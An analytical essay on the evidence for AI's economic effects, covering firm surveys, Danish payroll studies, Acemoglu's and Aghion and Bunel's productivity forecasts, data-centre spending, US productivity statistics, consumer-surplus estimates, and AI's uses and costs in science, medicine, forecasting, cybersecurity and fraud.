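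Both results can be true, because one is a share of firms and the other is an average. If nine firms in ten gain nothing and the tenth gains 6%, the average gain is 0.6%. The survey's answer bands produce the same effect. The finance executives chose from a set of bands, and Baslandze and colleagues counted "little to no change", for example, as zero and "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)" as 3%. If four-fifths of executives had chosen the first of these bands for revenue and the rest the second, with no change in employment, the average gain would again be 0.6%.

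The forecasts are harder to reconcile, because the finance executives expected more from 2026 alone than the executives in the larger survey expected from three years. The US firms may have better prospects, but neither group can observe what would have happened without AI, and one may be badly wrong.

Firms also spend little on AI, so small effects are to be expected. Firms with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend a median of $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and larger firms planned to spend $258. Most of this money goes to subscriptions, services and training. The gains firms report come mainly from better products and reaching customers more effectively. Some of the extra revenue from reaching customers may come at competitors' expense, in which case the firm gains more than the economy does.

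Executives at smaller firms told Baslandze and colleagues that AI had raised revenue by about 0.5% in 2025 and left employment almost unchanged. When asked directly about output per worker, however, they said AI had raised it by 1.7%. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay before extra output turns into revenue, along with quality improvements that revenue doesn't yet show. The executives may also be overestimating how much AI helps, as METR's programmers did when they felt faster but were working more slowly.

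### Danish pay records

Payroll records avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's impression of AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as marketing, IT support and teaching. Like Chen and Stratton, they used difference-in-differences.

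Workers in one study said chatbots made them more productive, but the savings were modest. The study's first version, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that chatbots saved about 3% of working time on average, or roughly an hour a week. The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (March 2026), finds no effect on earnings or recorded hours for individual workers or whole workplaces, and rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

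An average of zero could hide large gains for a few people, so Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at the groups most likely to benefit. According to the abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they found no effect among intensive users, early adopters, workers who reported large gains or workplaces that had invested heavily. They also found none in occupations with flexible pay, so rigid wages can't be the whole explanation.

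The study makes it unlikely that chatbots had already caused large pay rises or job cuts at the workplaces that used them. It is weaker evidence about what those workplaces produced, because a marketing team that saves an hour a week can write more advertisements, write better ones or take longer breaks without changing anyone's pay or recorded hours. Comparing users with non-users would also miss anything that affected both equally, such as lower demand for a whole occupation. The records end before coding agents were widely used.

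Some of the saved time went into new work. In a summary of their research, Humlum and Vestergaard note, for example, that teachers now use chatbots to detect homework that pupils have written with chatbots. If a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans and spends it looking for cheating, her pupils may be no better off.

### Is it too early to tell?

The usual explanation for weak results is that firms need time to retrain and reorganise, as factories did when they adopted electricity. *AI, productivity, and work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues) links this delay to the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity can fall before it rises.

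Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a week. For a year, five of them stop their usual work to retrain colleagues and redesign the process, and weekly output falls to 95. The new process then lets all 100 produce 110 units a week. Someone who measured productivity during the first year would report a 5% loss from a project that eventually produced a 10% gain. The five employees spent that year creating a better way of working, which is valuable, but the firm's accounts don't count it as output.

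Some delay is probably real. Reviewers need time to learn an unfamiliar program, and a firm may wait until a contract ends before it changes suppliers or roles. Jellyfish adds that many companies have used AI for bug backlogs and maintenance because mistakes there are less risky, so they haven't yet tried it on the work that earns the most money.

But supporters can use this argument to excuse any disappointing result by saying that the gains will come later. To make it testable, they have to predict where the gains should appear first. Firms that adopted AI earlier should pull ahead of similar firms that adopted it later, and the gap should grow with time. Among firms that adopted it at the same time, those that retrained staff and redesigned work should do better than those that only bought subscriptions. If neither happened after several years, that would count strongly against the argument.

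The evidence for the delay argument is mixed so far. Chen and Stratton's estimate of finished work rose when they added five months of data, which fits the argument. But better agents could have produced the same rise without any reorganisation. In Denmark, neither early adopters nor workplaces that invested heavily showed an effect on pay or hours after two years. This counts somewhat against the argument, but two years is a short time to redesign a workplace, and pay is an indirect measure of output.

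Firms' low spending on AI is also hard to reconcile with the idea that they are going through a costly period of adjustment. A few hundred dollars per employee, mostly for subscriptions and other services, doesn't look like a major redesign. The figures leave out staff time, which may be part of the cost. But if firms aren't reorganising at all, they won't see the gains just by waiting.

The finance executives also expected AI to raise revenue per worker by about 1.8% in 2026, three times the 2025 figure of 0.6%. If the next survey shows another 0.6% rise, and executives again predict large gains for the following year, they are probably overestimating what AI does for them.

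## Measuring AI's effect on the whole economy

Executives can only guess what their firms would have produced without AI, and economists have the same problem with whole countries. To estimate the national effect, they either add up the savings on individual tasks or look for a change in official statistics. The two best-known task-based forecasts differ by a factor of ten, although they use the same formula.

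### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, which links savings on particular tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of an economy, and new software cuts its cost by a quarter. The country can then produce what it did before with 0.5% fewer resources, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%. Even if the software made bookkeeping free, the gain would be only about 2%. This calculation is a useful check on big claims, because even a large saving on a small activity adds little to the whole economy.

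Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to forecast AI's effect over ten years. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, first released the paper in 2024. He needed four inputs:

1. Tasks that AI could speed up make up 19.9% of the economy. This figure comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and co-authors, who rated which tasks a language model could make much quicker.
2. Using AI would be worth the cost on 23% of those tasks. Svanberg and co-authors had estimated this for computer vision (software that interprets images), at the prices of the time.
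3. AI would cut labour costs on the affected tasks by 27%. This is the average of 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing trial and 14% from an early version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer-support study.
4. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of these tasks.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the affected share of the economy, 4.6%. Multiplying the other two gives the average cost saving, 14.4%. The forecast is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over the decade, less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Some people instead cite 0.71%, from an April 2024 draft that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) discusses. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high and expected less than 0.55%, because many of the remaining tasks would be harder for AI than those in the early trials.

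### The same formula with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the research into Acemoglu's formula and got 6.8% over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both groups of inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
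| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The biggest difference is in the share of the economy that AI could affect. Aghion and Bunel took 60% from a study by Pizzinelli and co-authors, which looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks people do. The 60% isn't a share of GDP (the value of everything a country produces), so Aghion and Bunel assumed that the GDP share would be similar. The 60% is probably too high for this formula, since a job can require abilities that AI has without AI making the work any cheaper.

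Aghion and Bunel's case is stronger on costs. Acemoglu's estimate that AI will be worthwhile on 23% of the tasks implies that it will get no cheaper in ten years. Aghion and Bunel used an estimate that computing costs were falling by 22% a year. At that rate, Svanberg and co-authors project that AI will be worthwhile on about half of the tasks by the end of the decade.

For the saving on labour, they added a study in which programmers finished a task 55.8% faster, and raised the customer-support figure to 25% because those agents improved over several months. The average of 55.8%, 40% and 25% is about 40%. Acemoglu had left out the programming study because its single task was too narrow. The average also mixes time saved with output per hour. A worker who gets 25% more done per hour needs only 20% less time for each job.

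Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, depending on which studies they use. The OECD working paper *Miracle or Myth?* estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which forecasts for labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. They note that most of these studies add up tasks in much the same way.

In September 2026, Anthropic published scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors. Total factor productivity rises over six years by 0.7% in their "modest" scenario, 3.1% in the "substantial" one and 13.4% in the "extreme" one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy, the same share that Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs imply. It is extreme because it assumes that costs on the affected tasks fall by more than half by 2030.

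### Which inputs are out of date?

The 23% figure is out of date because AI prices have fallen. In Svanberg and co-authors' fastest scenario, costs halved every year and AI became worthwhile on about 80% of tasks within ten years. Roodman and Emberson more recently estimated that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls 47% every quarter, or about 92% a year. But firms also pay to install AI and check its output, and those costs have presumably fallen much less, so the share of tasks on which AI is worthwhile could still be well below 80%.

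Acemoglu expected AI to affect 4.6% of the economy after ten years, but by the second quarter of 2026, American workers were already using generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours. If AI cut the cost of the work done in those hours by the 14.4% he assumed, the gain so far would be about 0.9% (6.3% × 14.4%), more than he forecast for the decade. But using AI during an hour doesn't necessarily make that hour's work 14.4% cheaper, because the worker may only have asked a chatbot two questions.

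The size of the saving is now the most doubtful input. Noy and Zhang tested GPT-3.5, and today's models can do much more. But Alibaba's assistant shortened chats by only 4% when agents used it, and experienced programmers took longer with AI in early 2025. Trials of individual workers also don't measure delays later in the process. In Chen and Stratton's latest figures, firms with coding agents submitted 36% more code but finished only about 14% more tasks. The formula requires the saving on finished work, and good estimates of that exist for very few occupations.

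Labour's share matters least. Aghion and Bunel's figure of 57% looks a little high, since the share was 52.7% across US nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, but correcting it would lower their forecast by less than a tenth.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem counts only savings on things the economy already produces. A drug for a previously untreatable disease doesn't make an existing task cheaper, so the calculation leaves out its value. Omitting faster research is more serious, because a lasting increase in the supply of new ideas could raise the growth rate itself, whereas cheaper bookkeeping raises productivity once and growth then returns to its old rate. Aghion and Bunel also leave this effect out, and say that their estimate may therefore be a lower bound.

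*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's effects on the economy while dismissing its effect on research in a single sentence. It suggests that even a mild change, such as more fields making advances with computing-heavy methods, could double productivity growth. That is possible, but the size and timing are guesswork. Aghion and Bunel point out that a program can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them.

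Other omissions could make the estimate too high. A few large companies dominate the data and computing power that AI needs. Aghion and Bunel worry that these companies could keep out new competitors and slow growth, as they think happened after the internet spread. The theorem is also accurate only for small changes. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, simply multiplying the inputs gives 14.4%, a percentage point more than the full model gives.

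Comparing AI with earlier technologies avoids having to list every effect, because the historical figures already include new products and reorganised factories. Annual productivity growth rose by about 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s, and by about 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. Aghion and Bunel take these as a plausible range for AI. However, electricity and computers are famous because they succeeded, so the comparison largely assumes that AI will succeed too.

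Haskel has tried another method, projecting forward from what firms already invest in software, data and similar assets. His estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, a summary of a talk he gave.

### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone benefits from it. If a company built a data centre and never switched it on, the construction would still count towards GDP in the year it took place. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in such spending between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year.

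The data-centre boom has raised GDP by much less than the amount spent on it. Furman, a former head of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the effect using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) found that by the third quarter of 2026 the boom had made GDP only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been.

Imports explain most of the difference. When an American company buys a foreign chip, the national accounts add the purchase to investment and subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that three-quarters of this came from abroad, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP.

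The rise in AI companies' share prices had a similar effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the building and the share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These gains don't depend on AI being useful to anyone yet, and they could reverse. In the same model, if the boom ended and the share gains were lost, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

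None of these figures includes the benefit of using AI. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also warns, in *What If?*, that the Fed's model tends to produce small effects, partly because economists fitted it to data from calmer times. The boost from building data centres may therefore be bigger than 0.6%, but even a bigger figure wouldn't measure what people gain from using them.

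The building boom also raises prices for people outside the industry. Carollo and colleagues, in the Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, find that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to raise overall inflation. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, had reported in May that the increases were reaching consumer electronics.

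### The official productivity figures

If using AI makes work more productive, output per hour should eventually rise. On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labour productivity in US nonfarm businesses 2.4% above its level a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. ChatGPT did not exist in 2020, so productivity can grow this fast in a quarter without it.

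How much of the 2.4% to credit to AI depends on what growth would have been that year without it. The figure is 0.9 points above the average for the 2007 to 2019 business cycle, but only 0.2 points above the average since 1947 and 0.1 points above the average since late 2019. Someone could therefore use the same official figure to claim a large effect or almost none. None of these averages shows what growth would have been in the same year without AI.

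The effect is also small compared with the errors in the data. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a lower figure for the same twelve months. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) links the change to a large upward revision of GDP. The change added 0.3 points to productivity growth, more than four times the yearly gain Acemoglu forecast and nearly half of Aghion and Bunel's. Hiring, interest rates and shifts between industries also move productivity from year to year, so one year's growth isn't enough to isolate AI's effect.

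A longer run of data helps, but the timing of the rise in US productivity growth doesn't fit AI very well. Carollo and colleagues accept that growth has risen, but conclude that most of the increase came before generative AI spread. They find small and mixed effects on the labour market, with some evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations. Pethokoukis, an optimist about AI, reads the paper in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* (2026) as concluding that AI isn't yet playing much of a role, if any.

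Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, so the analysis leaves out the newest models and the fast third quarter. Later data can't change when the pickup began, but they could show that AI has since started adding to it. The staff economists think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

Industry figures give more support to an AI effect. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than in the economy as a whole since generative AI arrived. The analyst Eric Basmajian grouped information with finance and professional services, the other industries that use AI most. Output per worker in the three has grown about 5% a year since the end of 2022, up from an earlier trend of 2.2%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff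 is real but narrow* (2026). They produce roughly a quarter of private output, so the extra 2.8 points would add about 0.7 points a year to growth in the whole private economy, which happens to be almost exactly what Aghion and Bunel forecast.

Crediting AI with all of the upturn in productivity would be too generous. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argues that the upturn began in 2022, as interest rates rose and well before today's AI agents existed. He also finds that productivity has barely risen in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where people can use the same chatbots. American technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and output per worker rises when a company stops replacing workers who leave. In the information sector, output grew 35% from late 2022 to mid-2026 while employment fell 10%. But that sector also includes companies that sell computing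 power, whose data centres can produce a lot of revenue with few staff even if customers gain little from what they buy.

### The dispute over the J-curve

Supporters of a large AI effect explain weak early figures with the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed for technologies such as electricity and computers. Productivity statistics mostly don't count the time firms spend on retraining and redesign as output, so they understate productivity at first. Once this investment starts to raise output, the statistics include the extra output but not the investment that produced it, and so overstate productivity.

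Suppose an economy normally produces 100 units a year. One year, people spend time worth 2 units on retraining and redesign, so statisticians record an output of 98. The next year everyone returns to their usual work, and the new methods raise output to 103. Measured productivity falls 2% and then jumps about 5%, although the real improvement is 3%. Under this theory, a slump can therefore come before real gains, and a sudden boom can overstate them.

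In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the boom had started and that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of the J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, who accepts that early job cuts in technology were probably a correction after the pandemic. But because the cuts continued while the industry boomed, he infers that AI is making a large contribution. Imas, who had previously seen no AI effect in the national figures, changed his mind in March after a big upward revision.

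Andrew McAfee, writing as geekway, agrees with Brynjolfsson in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. McAfee, Brynjolfsson and Rock co-founded a company that advises businesses on AI, and McAfee invites readers to contact it. All three have studied the subject for many years, but they also gain if executives believe that AI has begun to raise productivity.

*The Economist* was unconvinced. Its article *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* accepted that AI was improving fast but saw much less effect on output. It objected that some estimates assume workers put all the time they save to productive use. In a speech on 17 February, published in *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026), San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly called AI's effect on productivity growth uncertain and recommended looking for early indicators.

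The claimed increase is also large compared with AI's estimated effect. The calculation from working hours put AI's total productivity gain at about 0.9% by mid-2026, spread over more than three years. If productivity had been growing at 1.5% a year, as in the previous business cycle, doubling that rate would take another 1.5 points in a single year. AI could have contributed, but most of the increase would have to come from something else, unless AI saves far more time than the trials suggest.

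The J-curve also predicts a dip before the rise, but US productivity growth has picked up since 2019 instead of slowing. Something else may have hidden the dip, or firms may have invested too little in reorganisation to cause one, in which case the later gains would be smaller. Burn-Murdoch's finding about other countries is harder to interpret, because Europe may be at an earlier point on the curve. The J-curve can explain both a rise in America and the lack of one in Europe, so neither gives it much support. It would have more support if European productivity dipped and then rose in the industries that had spent most on retraining.

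### Why job losses are a poor measure of value

A job count doesn't measure output, though people on both sides often treat lost jobs as the real proof that AI works. If a firm replaces ten people who together cost $1 million a year with AI that does the same work for $950,000, ten people lose their jobs and the gain is only $50,000 a year. If another firm keeps its ten people and AI helps them produce $200,000 more a year at little cost, the gain is about four times as large.

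EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports contrasting accounts of how AI affects the need for economists. Furman estimated in November that about 10 people with AI could do much of the analysis at the Council of Economic Advisers, which had roughly 35 staff when he ran it. Casey Mulligan, who also worked there, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists. When analysis gets cheaper, an office may cut staff or ask for more analysis, depending on its budget and how much it wants to know.

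The same article describes an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research centre. The lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival. This is evidence against large job losses so far. It doesn't show that AI has no value, because a tool that makes people better at their jobs without replacing them would produce the same result.

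Payrolls have nevertheless shrunk in some industries that use AI heavily, including by 10% in the information sector. This doesn't contradict the Yale analysis, because a few industries can shrink without producing a clear link across the whole economy. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom plausibly explain at least part of the information sector's fall. Even if AI caused all of it, the number of lost jobs wouldn't show whether the work is now done well, badly or not at all.

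Companies' own explanations for job cuts are even less reliable. Employers named AI as the reason for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of the total and more than any other reason. But executives may prefer to tell investors that they are adopting AI than that sales are weak. Goldman Sachs estimated that employment in the most exposed industries was only about 10,000 jobs below its trend over three months, and that hiring to build AI infrastructure had roughly offset this shortfall. In a separate note, the bank found weaker job growth in industries that used AI more, but this correlation can't show that AI was the cause. Its economist Joseph Briggs observes that companies tend to automate and cut staff during downturns. A recession could therefore lead to many AI layoffs even if the technology had hardly changed that year.

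Workers can also keep their jobs but see little of the gain. In the year when US productivity rose 2.4%, hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation, and labour's share of output fell to its lowest level since records began in 1947.

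## Benefits and harms that output figures miss

People can gain from AI without earning more. Someone who asks a free chatbot to explain a lease or work out what is wrong with the boiler might save a fee or an afternoon. GDP doesn't rise as a result, and it falls slightly if she would otherwise have paid a plumber. Harmful events can also raise GDP. *What is generative AI worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, gives the example of a natural disaster, after which people spend money on repairs.

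### Putting a price on free chatbots

Economists can estimate what a free service is worth by offering people money to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this with American users of generative AI in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, for an amount chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

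Fewer people refuse as the offer rises. A graph of the share who refuse at each price is a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user. Suppose a service has five users, who would give it up for no less than $2, $5, $11, $100 and $480 a month. The average value is about $120 a month. Three of them would refuse an offer of $10, two would refuse $50 and one would refuse $200. The researchers never see the minimum prices, but they can work out the curve from the refusals if they ask enough people at each offer.

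Someone who gives up a paid subscription also saves the fee, so her answer should already allow for it. If a $20 subscription is worth $60 to her, she should accept anything above $40. The answers therefore measure consumer surplus directly, and the total for the country is:

yearly consumer surplus = average monthly value × number of users × 12

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
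| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

With no new users, the higher average value would have accounted for about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase. The latest estimate, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, is $183 billion for July 2026. The average value fell slightly between March and July, so the growth in those months came from new users. People who adopt AI later may have less use for it, which would lower the average even if earlier users valued it as much as before.

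### Weaknesses of the estimate

The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. Most of the total therefore comes from a minority who asked for large sums. In the example with five users, if the one who wanted $480 would really have accepted $100, the average would drop from $120 to $44.

These large sums are also the hardest to measure. About 12% of people refused even $500, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped everyone's value at that amount, which could make the estimate too low. However, the published average and median imply a curve on which about 18% of users would refuse $500. If only 12% did, the curve may overstate how many people value AI at more than $500.

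The offers were hypothetical, so nobody gave up AI or received money. People may ask for more when they lose no real money by refusing. Researchers can reduce this problem by carrying out the deal with a few participants, as in an earlier study of smartphone cameras, where one participant in 50 could actually be paid to have the camera taped over for a month. The participants in the AI survey also came from a website where people answer questionnaires for pay, and they may like digital tools more than most users do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that these biases probably affected every survey in much the same way, so the estimated growth in value is more reliable than the estimated level.

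A high price for giving up AI doesn't always mean that it has made someone's life better. A student might refuse $100 to give up her chatbot because her classmates would keep theirs, although she would mind much less if everyone lost access together. A swindler who writes fake invoices with a chatbot might refuse $500 to give it up, and his refusal would count as a benefit just as a translator's would. The survey doesn't measure harm to other people, as its creators acknowledge.

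Adding the $183 billion to GDP would also count some benefits twice. Nearly half of the people surveyed in March used AI for work. If AI helps one of them earn a bonus, she will want more money to give up AI, but the extra work behind the bonus is already part of GDP.

Some people counted as consumers use AI for work, which also complicates the claim that users capture most of its value. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimate consumer surplus at $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue. They and their co-authors compare the newer estimate with $14.2 billion in worldwide revenue from consumers, which excludes what businesses pay. The surplus, however, includes people who use AI at work, sometimes on an employer's subscription. The gap is probably still large, but it is smaller than this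 comparison suggests.

### What general-purpose models have added to science and software

A survey of users can't measure the value of discoveries to people who never use a chatbot. General-purpose models have recently settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

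Researchers now have an answer they had wanted since the late 1970s. Other people have benefited little so far, because the proofs rule out a fast method that no program was using. Even if the result were more practical, GDP would capture little of its value, because anyone can read a published proof for free and national accounts mostly value university research at its cost.

AI can also check what mathematicians already know. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so its truth was not in doubt. But people had needed months to verify his 129 pages, and a group of mathematicians had been working on a computer-checkable version since 2024. Claude's proof provided one sooner, and the same method could make new proofs easier to trust.

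The mathematician Terence Tao described a similar division of labour in June, in an article quoted by Willison (2026). He imagined large projects in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. AI went further with VP ≠ VNP, where it wrote the proofs of a new result.

Machine-checked proofs have more immediate uses in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of free code that other programs reuse. Developers already look for faults in these libraries by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. A proof can cover every possible input, including those that fuzzing didn't test.

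The project took a few weeks, whereas an earlier proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. But the new proofs guarantee much less than bug-free software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover particular test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a computer with a RISC-V chip. Most phones and servers use other chips. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method but warns that verified systems can still have bugs, and that people mean very different things by "formally verified".

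Claude also patched some bugs during the project, and these patches may be its most direct benefit. But they help only people whose software includes them, and repairs can be slow to arrive. In another project, Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to search open-source software for security flaws. Independent firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated as serious, and 90.6% were real. However, Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* reports that only 97 fixes had reached the original projects, because people still had to write, review and release each one.

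Protein design is even further from benefiting people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes laboratory tests of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five human proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 of the 322 designs (about 11%) attached to their targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes, and another for one.

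GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes of these proteins, but specialised programs then worked out their chemical sequences and helped choose which ones to make, so the general-purpose model accounts for only part of the result. To know how much it added, we would need to know how often a specialised design program succeeds with the same five targets. GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a known structure and only had to write a new sequence for it. For two targets, 85% and 62% of those designs attached.

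A protein that attaches to its target may still be useless or toxic. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on toxicity or on how strongly the proteins act, and that none of the proteins is close to becoming a medicine. For now, researchers have a cheaper source of ideas to test, and any protein that becomes a drug candidate will face the same years of trials and regulatory review that Amodei and Narayanan describe.

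### Specialised systems with more immediate benefits

Some of the best evidence that AI has already benefited people comes from systems built for a single job. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read the breast X-rays without AI. In the other, radiologists had help from an AI system trained for this purpose.

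Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, or about 67 more for every 1,000 women with cancer. It produced no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, as ecancer reported in January 2026.

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings would be better evidence, because those cancers tend to be more dangerous. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance. It will take longer to learn whether fewer women die. Still, women in the trial did receive a more sensitive test, which is much closer to a real benefit than a protein that has only worked in a laboratory.

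AI hurricane forecasts have reached the public too. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools. AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that this model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Lowry (2026) found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to early September, the model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

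An extra day of reliable warning before a storm can save lives, but only if people hear the warning, believe it and are able to leave. Neither forecast scores nor output figures measure any of this. People who board up their windows in time may even lower GDP by spending less on repairs.

These two systems refute the broader claim that AI as a whole has produced nothing useful, but they are not evidence about chatbots.

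### Cyberattacks, dearer phones and fraud

The skills that help a model fix security flaws also help it exploit them. Anthropic acknowledges that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both. Criminals and spies don't need the strongest models. In 2025, suspected Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code in a campaign against about 30 organisations, according to SC Media.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Their methods weren't new, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had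 seen.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7 a day in the spring. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the count can't show how many would have happened without it. The count also leaves out breaches that the victims never noticed.

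Defenders may benefit more from AI than attackers in the long run. Anthropic compares AI with fuzzing, which people once feared would help attackers but is now a standard way to protect software. But fixes arrive slowly, which is a reason to expect trouble in the meantime. A company has to install the fix for every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that hasn't been repaired.

Data centres' demand for memory chips also imposes costs on people who don't use AI. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity. The market researcher IDC therefore expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC also expects shipments of both phones and personal computers to fall by about 14%.

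Part of the rise in the average price comes from cheap phones disappearing, so a particular model may not cost 29% more. But that doesn't help people who can only afford a cheap phone, because IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

Someone who can no longer afford a phone loses consumer surplus, just as a chatbot user gains it. Suppose a phone is worth $250 to her and used to cost $180. If the price rises to $260 and she goes without, she loses $70 of surplus. A survey of how much American chatbot users value AI will not count her loss.

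AI has also made it easy to produce songs for streaming fraud. Fraudsters can upload songs to a streaming service and have automated accounts play them, which diverts royalties from real musicians. Deezer, a streaming company, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, but up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, 2026).

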